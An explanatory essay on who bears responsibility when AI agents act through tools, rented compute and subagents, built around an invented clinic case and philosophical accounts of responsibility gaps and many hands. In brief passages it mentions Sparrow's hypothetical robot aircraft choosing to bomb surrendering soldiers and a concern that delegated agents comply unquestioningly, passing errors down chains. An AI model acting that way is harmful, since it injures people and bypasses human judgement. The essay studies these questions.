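# Who is responsible when an AI agent's decisions pass through tools, rented compute and subagents

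## How an AI agent's decision comes to depend on other systems, and what responsibility means

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task by choosing one action after another, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. The person or organisation that gives it the task is the delegator. Most agents use programs that other companies wrote, on machines that other companies own, and many can start other agents and give them parts of the task. When the result harms someone, several parties will have contributed to it, and most will have seen only part of what happened.

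Two older ideas shape the debate about such cases. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for a responsible person but no one meets the conditions for being one. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. In both, responsibility depends on what each contributor controlled and knew, and with AI agents that depends a good deal on how the software works.

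### Calling a tool

A tool is an outside program or service that an agent calls and whose output it uses. The language model at the centre of the agent cannot run a program itself, so other software runs the tool for it. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the process. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and the form its inputs must take. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and the inputs. The other software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

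The agent sends a tool a short request and gets back a result, but the model never receives the tool's code. If the tool returns a wrong answer in the right format, the model can do little to detect the error except judge whether the answer looks plausible.

Different companies may own the systems that carry out an agent's tool calls, depending on the tool. Most calls go to software run by the business that built the agent, though that software may pass the request on to another company. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, where several searches may take place before the business's software receives anything.

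The tool maker also sees little of what the agent is doing. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool's server receives only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the application that hosts the agent. This is sensible for privacy, but a company matching names for an agent may have no way to tell whether the matches will be used to clean up a mailing list or to decide who gets a medical appointment.

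### Running on rented compute

Rented compute is another company's computing power, used to run the agent or its subagents. An agent can depend on it in two places. The language model runs on servers that may belong to its developer or to a cloud company. The commands the model requests run elsewhere, usually in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that limits the damage a bad command can do. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service in which the program that calls the model is separate from the sandbox, and a log of every model call, tool call and result connects the two. Such a log is a trace, the stored record of what each agent received, produced and did during a task. It shows what went into an outside tool and what came out, but not what happened inside the tool.

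By default, each session on that service gets a new cloud sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. Customers can also run the sandbox on their own machines or with a provider such as Cloudflare or Modal, an option introduced in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The sandbox receives commands and files and returns outputs, error messages and changed files. The provider has no part in choosing the commands, but the machine it supplies can affect the result. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that when 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs ended early or needed a restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

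### Starting subagents

A subagent is an AI agent that another AI agent starts to do part of a task. The lead agent, which engineers call an "orchestrator", receives the task, divides it and passes the parts on. Technically, starting a subagent is a tool call handled by another language model. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any agent by four components: an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. Its lead agent fills in these components for each piece of work and gets back a short summary, any files, and error messages if the subagent failed. The lead agent can only delegate or finish, so it never acts on the outside world directly.

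A good deal of information is lost as a task passes from the delegator to a subagent and back. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide to its kit for building agents, a subagent ordinarily starts with standing instructions, a set of tools and a prompt from the lead agent, but none of the lead agent's earlier conversation with the delegator. If the delegator gave a warning in that conversation, it reaches the subagent only if the lead agent repeats it. (The exception is a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation.) Only the subagent's final message returns to the lead agent, which may condense it further before the delegator reads anything.

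Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. Ruan and colleagues' four components cover little of this. The list of tools gives a subagent a kind of authority, since it fixes what the subagent can do, but nothing in the handover settles who is responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains of delegation, because current models comply with any request that does not trigger a firm safety rule. A slight misunderstanding at the top can therefore pass through every level unchallenged.

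In one feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes a short script that starts subagents and holds their intermediate results. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a run uses dozens to hundreds of subagents, with a limit of 1,000, and the model receives only the final answer. Depending on the settings, the user may see the plan and approve it first. During the run, the user can stop it or answer requests for permission, but cannot give it new directions. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the developer Jarred Sumner used the feature to move a program called Bun from one programming language to another in eleven days. Hundreds of agents wrote the new files in parallel, with two reviewers on each file.

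Zhang and colleagues describe a still larger team, in which one lead agent and 999 subagents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. Each subagent had its own virtual machine, and they shared notes through a database. It hardly mattered which subagent wrote which line, because proof-checking software tested every step. Most everyday work has no such checker, and an error by one subagent can pass into the work of the next.

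### An invented example: the cancelled appointment

In this invented case, a clinic manager asks an AI agent to cancel duplicate appointments for the coming month. The lead agent, running on a rented server, starts three subagents. The matching subagent sends the patient list to an outside record-matching tool, which wrongly merges two patients who share a name and date of birth. The lead agent passes the merged list to the cancelling subagent, which finds two appointments listed for the same person and cancels the later one. The checking subagent compares the cancellations with the merged list, finds that they agree, and approves them. The manager receives a message that the duplicates are gone, and one of the two patients then misses a treatment.

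The clinic's own records give the two patients different home addresses. No step in the run compares them.

| Party | Part in the case |
| :- | :- |
| Manager | Set the task, as delegator on the clinic's behalf, and read the final message |
| Clinic | Bought the agent, gave it access to the appointment book, and owes the patient care |
| Seller of the agent | Built the product, wrote its standing instructions and connected the matching tool |
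| Model developer | Trained the language model on which all four agents run |
| Tool maker | Built and runs the record-matching service |
| Compute provider | Owns the server on which the agents run |
| Lead agent | Divided the task, wrote the three prompts and passed results along |
| Matching subagent | Called the tool and returned the merged list |
| Cancelling subagent | Cancelled the real appointment |
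| Checking subagent | Tested the cancellations against the merged list and approved them |

### What "responsible" can mean

The question of which of these parties is responsible contains several questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that moral responsibility overlaps with causality, blameworthiness, liability, accountability and the responsibilities of a role, and that philosophers still dispute what distinguishes it from them.

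Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A party has it if it helped to bring the outcome about, in the way a burst pipe is responsible for a flood. Every party in the table has some of it, including the compute provider, so it does little to distinguish between them.

Blameworthiness means deserving moral blame, which requires much more than being part of the cause. Answerability means owing others an explanation and a response, whether or not one deserves blame. The clinic plausibly owes the patient an account of what happened and a new appointment even if nobody on its staff was careless. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty. The law may impose it without fault, so a company may have to compensate someone even if it took every reasonable precaution.

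A role carries duties even before anything has gone wrong. A manager who runs the appointment book has to keep it accurate, and handing the work to an agent does not obviously end that duty. Neglecting a duty is a common ground for blame afterwards, but a person can neglect a duty without causing any harm to be blamed for. A manager who approves a list of cancellations without reading it has been careless even if every entry happens to be correct.

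Engineers often use "accountability" in another sense. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a system accountable when an auditor can determine from its records whether it complied with policy, and can assign responsibility for violations. This definition concerns the quality of the evidence. A clinic could keep flawless records without giving anyone the job of telephoning the patient.

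### The control and knowledge conditions

Most of the philosophical argument is about blameworthiness, because it has the strictest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three that most accounts share: the person must have a causal connection to the outcome, normally with some control over it; must be able to know and consider the possible consequences; and must act freely, since we tend to excuse people who had no other choice. Arguments about which humans are to blame mostly concern the first two.

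Under the control condition, people deserve blame for an outcome only if they could have influenced it by acting differently. The knowledge condition also requires that they knew, or could reasonably have known, that what they did might lead to harm.

It is difficult to judge what someone "could reasonably have known." The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a self-copying program onto the early internet and found that it spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse now, but such programs were nearly unknown then, so it was fair to ask whether he was negligent. Similarly, a manager who had no reason to expect wrongly merged records in the first month of using an agent may have plenty of reason after a year of news reports about them.

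Ignorance can also come from how someone else designed the system. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One operator testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she did not notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Her ignorance may lessen her blame, and it is a reason to consider the responsibility of the people who designed the messages.

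In the clinic case, control and knowledge lie largely with different parties. The tool maker could have made the matching stricter, but does not know that a match will cancel someone's treatment. The manager knows the harm a missed treatment can do and could have asked to see the list first, but does not know that an outside tool was involved. It is less clear whether this excuses either of them, since the tool maker surely knows that record matching sometimes goes wrong, and the manager knows that software makes mistakes. Several people in the table could be to blame if such general knowledge is enough. But if blame requires foreseeing something close to this particular failure, there may be no one to blame, and the case begins to look like one of Matthias's gaps.

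### Two questions

One question is who is responsible to the patient, and in which of these senses. The clinic may be answerable and the seller liable even if no one is blameworthy, or several people may be blameworthy.

The other question is whether "the agent did it" still refers to one thing. The lead agent accepted the task but never opened the appointment book. The cancelling subagent made the harmful change, working from a list it had not helped draw up. All four agents run on the same model, but by Ruan and colleagues' description they are different agents because their instructions, contexts and tools differ. Even a single subagent may not be one continuous agent. In Anthropic's workflows, a subagent that stalls starts over from the same prompt, up to five times. The new attempt has no record of the old one, although any files the old one changed stay changed.

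The trace may not help much. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but omits the other agent that started the task. A log like that would show the clinic which subagent cancelled the appointment, but not which agent had started the task. A receptionist who tells the patient that "the agent" cancelled the appointment could mean that subagent, the lead agent, all four agents together, the model they run on or the product the clinic bought. The model and the product come from different companies, and each company could correctly say that it never chose to cancel anything.

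## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

Some philosophers think that a harm like the missed treatment can leave nobody to blame, however well the clinic investigates it. Matthias argued this in *The responsibility gap* in 2004, using lifts, robot dogs and Mars rovers as examples, and most later writers start from his argument.

### Matthias's argument

He begins with ordinary machines and the usual conditions for responsibility, which are control and knowledge. Under these conditions, the user is normally responsible as long as the machine works as its manual describes, because the user can learn from the manual what to expect. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible.

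Matthias accepts that occasionally no one is responsible for a loss. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a rover across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. But he worries that learning machines will cause more and more harms over which no one had enough control.

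Suppose the rover learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. Again it falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover acted on information it gathered on Mars. The general argument goes like this:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
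2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do in a particular situation.
3. Human supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine has information the supervisor lacks, or works too fast, or does a job for which no expert is available.
4. Society will not give such machines up, since simpler programs cannot do the same work.
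5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias supports the second premise by going through four types of machine. Symbolic systems store their knowledge as written rules. Their programmers may not know the order in which the program will apply the rules, but they can read and correct the rules themselves. Neural networks store what they have learned as numerical weights. People cannot inspect the weights to see what a network has failed to learn, so they can only test it with examples. Some networks also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so making mistakes is part of how they learn. The maker of a lift that adapts to a building's traffic may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but cannot predict whether the lift will leave an executive stuck on the 34th floor on a particular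 morning.

Genetic programming, his third type, produces programs through variation and selection, so no person writes the final code. The fourth is the autonomous agent, such as a program that indexes the internet or a robot vacuum cleaner. It operates where its maker can't see it, and the maker may not learn of a fault until much later.

"In principle" is a strong phrase that fits some of these machines better than others. It fits a machine that keeps learning while people use it, because its behaviour comes to depend on people and events its maker knows nothing about. If a network has finished learning, the maker can at least test the version customers will get, although no set of tests covers everything.

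To support the third premise, Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A false alarm can still cause a good deal of distress and expense, but requiring a specialist to check every result would defeat the program's purpose.

He argues that society must either stop using learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. He also thinks the gap extends to legal liability, but this is less convincing because the law can impose liability without fault.

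### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow reaches a harsher conclusion about autonomous weapons. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but acted for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we could charge when a robot does it.

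He does not think the programmers can be held responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a weapon that learns and makes its own choices will sometimes do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares them to parents whose children have left their care.

The commanding officer is a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible for any deaths they cause. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning holds for existing weapons, but he thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it.

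The remaining candidate is the machine, but we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it. For Sparrow, punishment requires suffering, and the machine would have to suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever suffer in this way. If they did, their deaths in battle would matter as much as those of human soldiers, and there would be little point in sending them instead.

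Autonomous weapons would be like child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are not mature enough to be responsible themselves. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He concludes that using these weapons is wrong, because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

The step about the officer is the weakest. Sparrow admits that what it means for a weapon to be able to choose otherwise is somewhat mysterious. Orders do not determine what human soldiers do either, yet we hold commanders responsible for some of it. The argument is also weaker for office work. The subagent cancelled the appointment because it acted on a bad list, not because it decided to wrong a patient. That makes the case look more like the stray shell than the war crime, and Sparrow holds whoever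 gave the order responsible for stray shells.

### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can open gaps in four kinds of responsibility, and that machine learning is only one of the causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Main causes | Example |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Many people and companies contribute; learning systems are opaque and hard to predict | A car crash that nobody involved could individually have predicted or prevented |
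| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another why they acted as they did | Opaque models, long chains of decisions, trade secrecy | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies | A contractor that cannot or will not explain errors in a state's welfare system |
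| Active responsibility | People who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | Unclear professional roles, poor training, pressure from superiors | A manager who sincerely believes that a product's effect on privacy is not the company's problem |

Settling who is to blame would not close the other three responsibility gaps. If the clinic's manager accepted full blame, the patient might still get no explanation of why the appointment disappeared. The active responsibility gap opens before any harm occurs. Perhaps nobody at the clinic or the seller thought it was their job to ask how the matching worked.

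Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn. They call Matthias and Sparrow's position "fatalism", the belief that the gap is new and intractable. This is a little unfair to Matthias, who ends his paper by asking for changes in moral practice and legislation, though he does not say what they should be.

### What a chain of agents adds

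Matthias's machines are hard to predict mainly because they keep learning while in use. The language model in an agent usually does not, because its weights stay fixed while it works. Part of his argument still applies, since the model is a neural network and acts unobserved by its maker. But much of the uncertainty in the clinic case comes from how the work was put together.

The lead agent divides the task and writes the subagents' prompts during the run, so nobody can write a manual beforehand that describes exactly what the system will do. In Matthias's account, the manual gives the user control. The system's parts also belong to different owners. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, and agencies for standards, traffic and licences. The manufacturer can choose its suppliers before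 it sells the car, but an agent may pick a tool in the middle of a job, and the tool's owner may have changed it the night before. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), expects the same problem with robots whose makers assemble them from ready-made packages of code.

This can happen even if no part of the system learns. The matching tool might follow a fixed rule that two records with the same name and date of birth belong to the same person. Its maker could predict with certainty how it would treat the two patients' records, and the seller knew that the matches would lead to cancellations. Together they knew enough to see the problem, but nobody combined the two facts.

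This makes a gap more likely in practice, but it also weakens the excuse. Matthias's lift maker could not have known what the lift would do, but the seller could have asked the tool maker or run a test with two patients who share a name and a birthday.

Parts of the chain may also be gone afterwards, since a subagent ends with its task and its sandbox may close too. That makes it harder to explain what happened, but it does not change who deserved blame at the time. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, similarly distinguish between difficulty in working out whom to blame and there being nobody to blame. Lost records do affect later cases, however, because people who never learn why one run went wrong can truthfully say they did not foresee the next failure.

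### The clinic on Matthias's terms

Matthias would first ask whether the product did what its seller said it would. If the seller promised that it removes duplicate appointments, then cancelling a real one is a failure like the exploding candle, and the seller is responsible. If the manual warned that some matches would be wrong and told the clinic to check them, the clinic is responsible. There would be a responsibility gap only if the seller could show that it could not have predicted an error like this one, which is hard to believe of a wrongly merged record.

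His premise about supervision does not fit well either. No human could keep up with a controller running 16 lifts in a 90-floor building, but a manager could read through one clinic's duplicates for a month.

Reading the list might not have helped, though. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire but depends on a computer to mark each object on the display as friend or foe. Similarly, the manager would have seen one name and one date of birth with two appointments, and would probably have approved the cancellation. Only the home addresses would have raised a doubt. If someone is at fault, it is more plausibly the person who designed the check without the addresses than the manager.

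So the clinic is a poor example of Matthias's gap. A better example would be an agent that handled bookings for a hundred hospitals every night, where the matching had passed every reasonable test and the error came from a combination of events that no one had thought to test.

### Blame for taking the risk

Even if no one could have predicted the harm, the people who released the machine knew they could not predict it and released it anyway. It seems fair to blame them for that.

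Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people often lack control and knowledge at the moment an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that they can still be responsible. A drunk driver also lacks control and knowledge at the moment of hitting a child, and we do not excuse the driver, who chose to drink and then to drive. In Porter's view, the people who design, approve and use an autonomous system likewise bring about their own loss of control and go ahead anyway, so they are answerable for the harm. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if they considered only the size and likelihood of the risk and ignored moral values, or if their purpose did not justify the risk.

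Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, if a machine posed an unacceptable risk, someone who designed, built or regulated it is indirectly to blame. If the risk was acceptable, the harm was an accident, like a crash involving a careful, sober driver with the sun in her eyes. They also call the idea of a gap incoherent, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there cannot be a reason to do something impossible. This argument works against anyone who says that blame is fitting and yet no one can receive it, but not against the more modest claim that a harm seems to call for blame when no one meets the conditions for it. The philosopher Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap to fill.

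The usual reply to the objection, which Matthias makes in his footnotes, is that knowing about a general risk is different from foreseeing a particular harm. He allows that a lift maker may be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as separate from responsibility for the stranded executive. He also thinks it doesn't help to know that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, since that is no guarantee against errors. Danaher adds that we do not generally call people reckless for making a useful device that could hurt someone. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog argues that there is no responsibility gap when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes, and that a gap is most plausible when they did not know that it could.

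As it stands, the reply would excuse too many people. The drunk driver did not foresee hitting this child either and knew only that drunk driving is dangerous, but we think that is enough to hold the driver responsible. Unlike the sober driver, the drunk driver took a serious risk for no good reason and could easily have avoided it.

Whether anyone could have foreseen a harm also depends on how the harm is described. In one of Porter's examples, a robot that adapts to its users helps the residents of a care home to stand up. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and together these make the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. No one could have been expected to think of the lawnmower, but a lifting robot pulling too hard is an obvious risk. Similarly, the seller could not have foreseen which patient would miss a treatment, but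 it could easily have foreseen that a program for deleting duplicates would sometimes delete something else. With enough customers, it could be almost certain that this would happen.

The objection therefore succeeds against people who took an unreasonable risk or ignored an easy way to reduce it, probably including some in the clinic case. The reply is right that it would be unfair to blame people for the remaining bad luck if they tested the system, gave clear warnings, limited the damage it could do and had a good reason to use it.

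It is often hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who would require the risk to be as low as is technologically feasible and would accept the accidents that remain, as we do when a properly built bridge collapses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this assumes we can set standards of care for AI as we do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. Porter agrees that it is unclear where negligence begins with such complex systems, since even regulators struggle to estimate the risks. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks may be right that every harm is either an accident or somebody's fault, but without agreed standards people can reasonably disagree about which it was.

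### The wish to punish

Even where someone is to blame for taking a risk, the blame may be slight compared with the harm. Danaher thinks this will leave people unsatisfied, because when somebody suffers a serious wrong, people want someone who deserves it to be punished. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm, but robots cannot deserve punishment and their makers usually will not either. He calls the result a retribution gap. The law can fill a gap in compensation fairly easily, by making companies pay without proof of fault or by setting up an insurance fund, but it cannot make someone deserve punishment in the same way.

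Danaher's evidence for the wish to punish comes from psychology experiments, in which people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to match the punishment to how blameworthy the person is, even when they say they favour deterrence. His claim about makers relies on a demanding standard, since he counts only intention, recklessness and gross negligence as grounds for retribution. A seller who carelessly left out the address check could be blameworthy, and have to pay compensation, without deserving punishment by this standard. A retribution gap can therefore exist even when someone is to blame.

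Danaher mainly fears that people will find scapegoats, and that some will blame the machine. He cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, which found that people blamed a delivery robot less when it explained what it was doing, and a 2004 study by Hinds and colleagues, which found that people held robots less responsible the less human they looked. Neither explanations nor appearance should affect whether a robot deserves blame, and a company could shift blame from itself to its robots by making them look human and explain little. Danaher also fears that people will lose respect for the law if there is never anyone to punish.

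One remedy would be to treat a company's senior managers like military commanders, who can be responsible for what their troops do. This might make companies more careful, but Danaher warns that it can be unjust. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he may not have known about the crimes.

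### Gaps worth having

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. He is concerned with choices where every option breaks a serious obligation, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whoever decides may feel guilty and face blame, whatever they choose. Handing the decision to another person mostly moves the distress to them, as when Facebook pays content moderators to look at disturbing material so that others do not have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but people escape the burden only if they do not then look for a human to blame.

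One objection is that someone still chose to use the machine. Danaher agrees that people can be responsible for that decision, but compares it to sending a dispute to an arbitrator, which may be justified whatever the arbitrator decides. The comparison is imperfect, because an arbitrator is a person whom the parties can ask for reasons and blame for a bad ruling. Danaher's better reply is that if a choice was truly tragic, it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome. But that is equally a reason to be lenient with a doctor who makes the choice without a machine.

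Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust, and he accepts that too much delegation could weaken our moral judgement. The argument would not excuse anyone at the clinic, which had time to keep both patients' appointments. It would have some force if both had needed the same slot and an agent had chosen between them after carefully weighing their cases.

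## The view that responsibility is shared among many people

Matthias worried that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to answer for it. Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) examined a more familiar problem in government, the problem of many hands, in which many people have some control and each can point to the others. Philosophers writing about political morality at the time had mostly overlooked it. Thompson complained in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a reprint of his argument, that they pictured a leader who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone.

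Thompson thinks the problem is real but that people give up on solving it too early. He believes we can hold individuals responsible much more often than the two usual answers suggest.

### The two answers he rejects

The hierarchical answer, associated with the sociologist Max Weber, is that the person highest in the chain of authority is responsible. Thompson objects that real organisations do not work like a chain, and that people at the top have only imperfect control over those below them. He also distrusts leaders who are quick to say "I accept full responsibility". They seldom suffer for it, they look courageous, and the public stops asking who else was involved. The chief executive of the company that sold the clinic its agent could accept responsibility in this way without the public ever learning that no step in the run compared the patients' addresses.

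The collective answer is that everyone in the organisation is responsible, or that the organisation itself is. This doesn't allow for degrees of responsibility. As Thompson put it in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), either all the members are equally to blame or all of them are excused. An engineer who warned about the matching tool would be judged the same way as the manager who ignored the warning. The collective answer also still affects individuals, since the people in a company bear part of any fine on it, and particular people have to carry out any reform.

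Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, not to fining or condemning it. Philosophers have argued at length about whether a group can be a moral agent, but he thinks the answer matters little in practice, because a fine can compensate and deter either way.

### The two tests for personal responsibility

Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as something they did or failed to do was a cause of it (the causal test) and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional test). These tests are close to Matthias's control and knowledge conditions, but differ in how strictly Thompson applies them.

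Thompson makes the causal test deliberately weak, as Dobel notes in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (1988), a review of Thompson's book on political ethics. A person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened had that person acted differently. A great many people pass this test, including whoever rented out the server on which the clinic's agent ran. But Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in distinguishing one cause among many from the cause we single out. Which cause we single out depends partly on what we expect of people. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but still be one of its most important causes if the executive neglected a duty. In the clinic's case, the seller had a duty to test its product, while the server worked as it should.

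Whether we can name someone responsible also depends on how we describe the outcome. There may be no individual who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but several who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, "the patient missed a treatment" is vaguer and harder to investigate than "nobody told the tool maker that a match could cancel an appointment."

The volitional test is whether the person could have done otherwise, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Dobel concludes that people with more power or knowledge are more responsible than people with less, and that those who opposed a policy are less responsible than those who promoted it. Thompson adds that calling one official more responsible than another does not settle what fraction of the compensation each should pay.

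People also remain responsible for what they did in earlier jobs. Thompson blamed Abe Beame for the accounting practices that had helped to cause New York's fiscal crisis, because Beame had been the city's budget director and controller before he became mayor. Thompson did not blame him for what he had to do as mayor to control the crisis. Similarly, an engineer who designed the agent's checks and then left the company would still be responsible for them.

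### The excuses

Much of Thompson's 1980 article examines the excuses that American officials gave for bad outcomes. Some officials denied being a cause, and others admitted it but said they had acted in ignorance or under pressure.

People in an organisation can often truthfully say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because most of them are replaceable. Thompson rejects this as an excuse because every possible replacement could say the same thing, and then nobody would be responsible. He therefore adjusts the causal test so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Suppose the seller says that every matching service on the market would have merged the two patients. Under the adjusted test, we set those other services aside. Without them, the wrong merge would have happened only if the seller connected this one,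 so connecting it was a cause.

The compute provider could argue that another company would have rented out a server. This argument fails for the same reason, but the provider hardly needs it, because it had no grounds to suspect anything was wrong.

A more respectable version is "someone else would have done worse". According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous graduate-student notes on the 1980 article, Thompson's example was Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep out a more willing successor. Someone who argues this way is claiming to have done the right thing more than offering an excuse, and we would want evidence for that claim.

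The defense "It wasn't my job" can succeed if the job really was remote from what happened. In the clinic case, the model developer has a fair claim to this defense, since its model received a wrong list from a tool and handled it as most people would have. The claim would be weaker if the developer had advertised the model as able to catch such errors.

The tool maker would more naturally say "I only advised". Its tool returned a suggestion that two records belonged to one person, and somebody else decided to cancel an appointment. According to the Wikisum notes, a later decision by another person can relieve an adviser of responsibility, depending on how much influence the adviser had. A political adviser whose minister weighs the advice and sometimes rejects it has a good excuse. Nobody in the clinic's run weighed the suggested match, so it had the effect of a decision. The tool maker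 may have a better defence if it could not have known that nobody would weigh the match.

The remaining excuse is "I did not know", which is what the clinic's manager would say. Thompson accepts it only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. He holds people responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they could not have been expected to foresee the particular mistake. An oil executive, for example, should know that crews in a hurry will cut corners. How much care we can demand depends partly on the stakes.

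So general knowledge can be enough for blame, at least for competent officials in organisations where certain faults recur. This standard seems right for the seller, whose job is to know how such products fail, but it is harsh on a manager who has never heard of such a mix-up.

Officials who say "I was ordered to", or more often "I had no choice", usually mean only that they did not choose the options in front of them. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and we should judge the choice against the alternatives that were available. Regulators may have had to allow deep-water drilling, for example, but they could have insisted that the oil companies spend more on safety.

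If an engineer at the seller had been told to release the agent by the end of the month, the engineer might have been fired for refusing. Writing a warning into the manual, or telling a superior that nobody had tested the matching, would have carried very little risk. If the engineer did these things and the company released the agent anyway, most of the blame moves to whoever gave the order.

### Putting someone in charge of the faults

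Thompson came to think that after a disaster such as an oil spill or a banking crisis, we can blame everyone who made a mistake appropriately and the harm will still seem out of proportion to all their faults together. In his later work he therefore asks who is responsible for the way an organisation works. Looking for the original designers often leads back to the problem of many hands, because a structure builds up over years and some of those who shaped it have left. He proposes naming people in advance to look for structural faults and either correct them or recommend changes, so that if they neglect the job, we know whom to blame for the next failure.

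These overseers need to be independent and knowledgeable, requirements that correspond to the absence of compulsion and of ignorance in the volitional test. It is hard to meet both, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it.

Thompson applies the idea to three official investigations. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 decided not to blame individuals. It wrote of a "failure of imagination" and stated that information "was not shared", without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson objects on practical grounds that reformers cannot redesign a job unless they know what the person in it decided and what else that person could have done. The commission did propose a new director of national intelligence with personal responsibility for coordination, but the director never got the powers over budgets and staff that the work required.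 A company could easily repeat this mistake by appointing a "head of AI safety" who cannot stop a release.

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 is closer to the clinic case, because it involved several companies. The commission that investigated it traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Several government agencies shared the oversight, and none had overall authority. The main agency was also responsible for promoting drilling, which conflicted with regulating it. The government later split that agency into three. Thompson also favours a citizens' council with a different outlook from the experts'. He admits that it is ironic to treat a problem of many hands by adding more, but argues that the new people would be different because oversight would be their only task.

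His third example is the agencies that gave high ratings to risky securities before the 2007 financial crisis. The banks that sold the securities chose the agencies and paid them. The US Senate adopted a proposal for an independent board that would choose the agency for each new security, but Congress dropped it from the final law. Thompson likes the proposal because the board would judge how well each agency performed, rather than duplicate the agencies' work by checking every rating itself.

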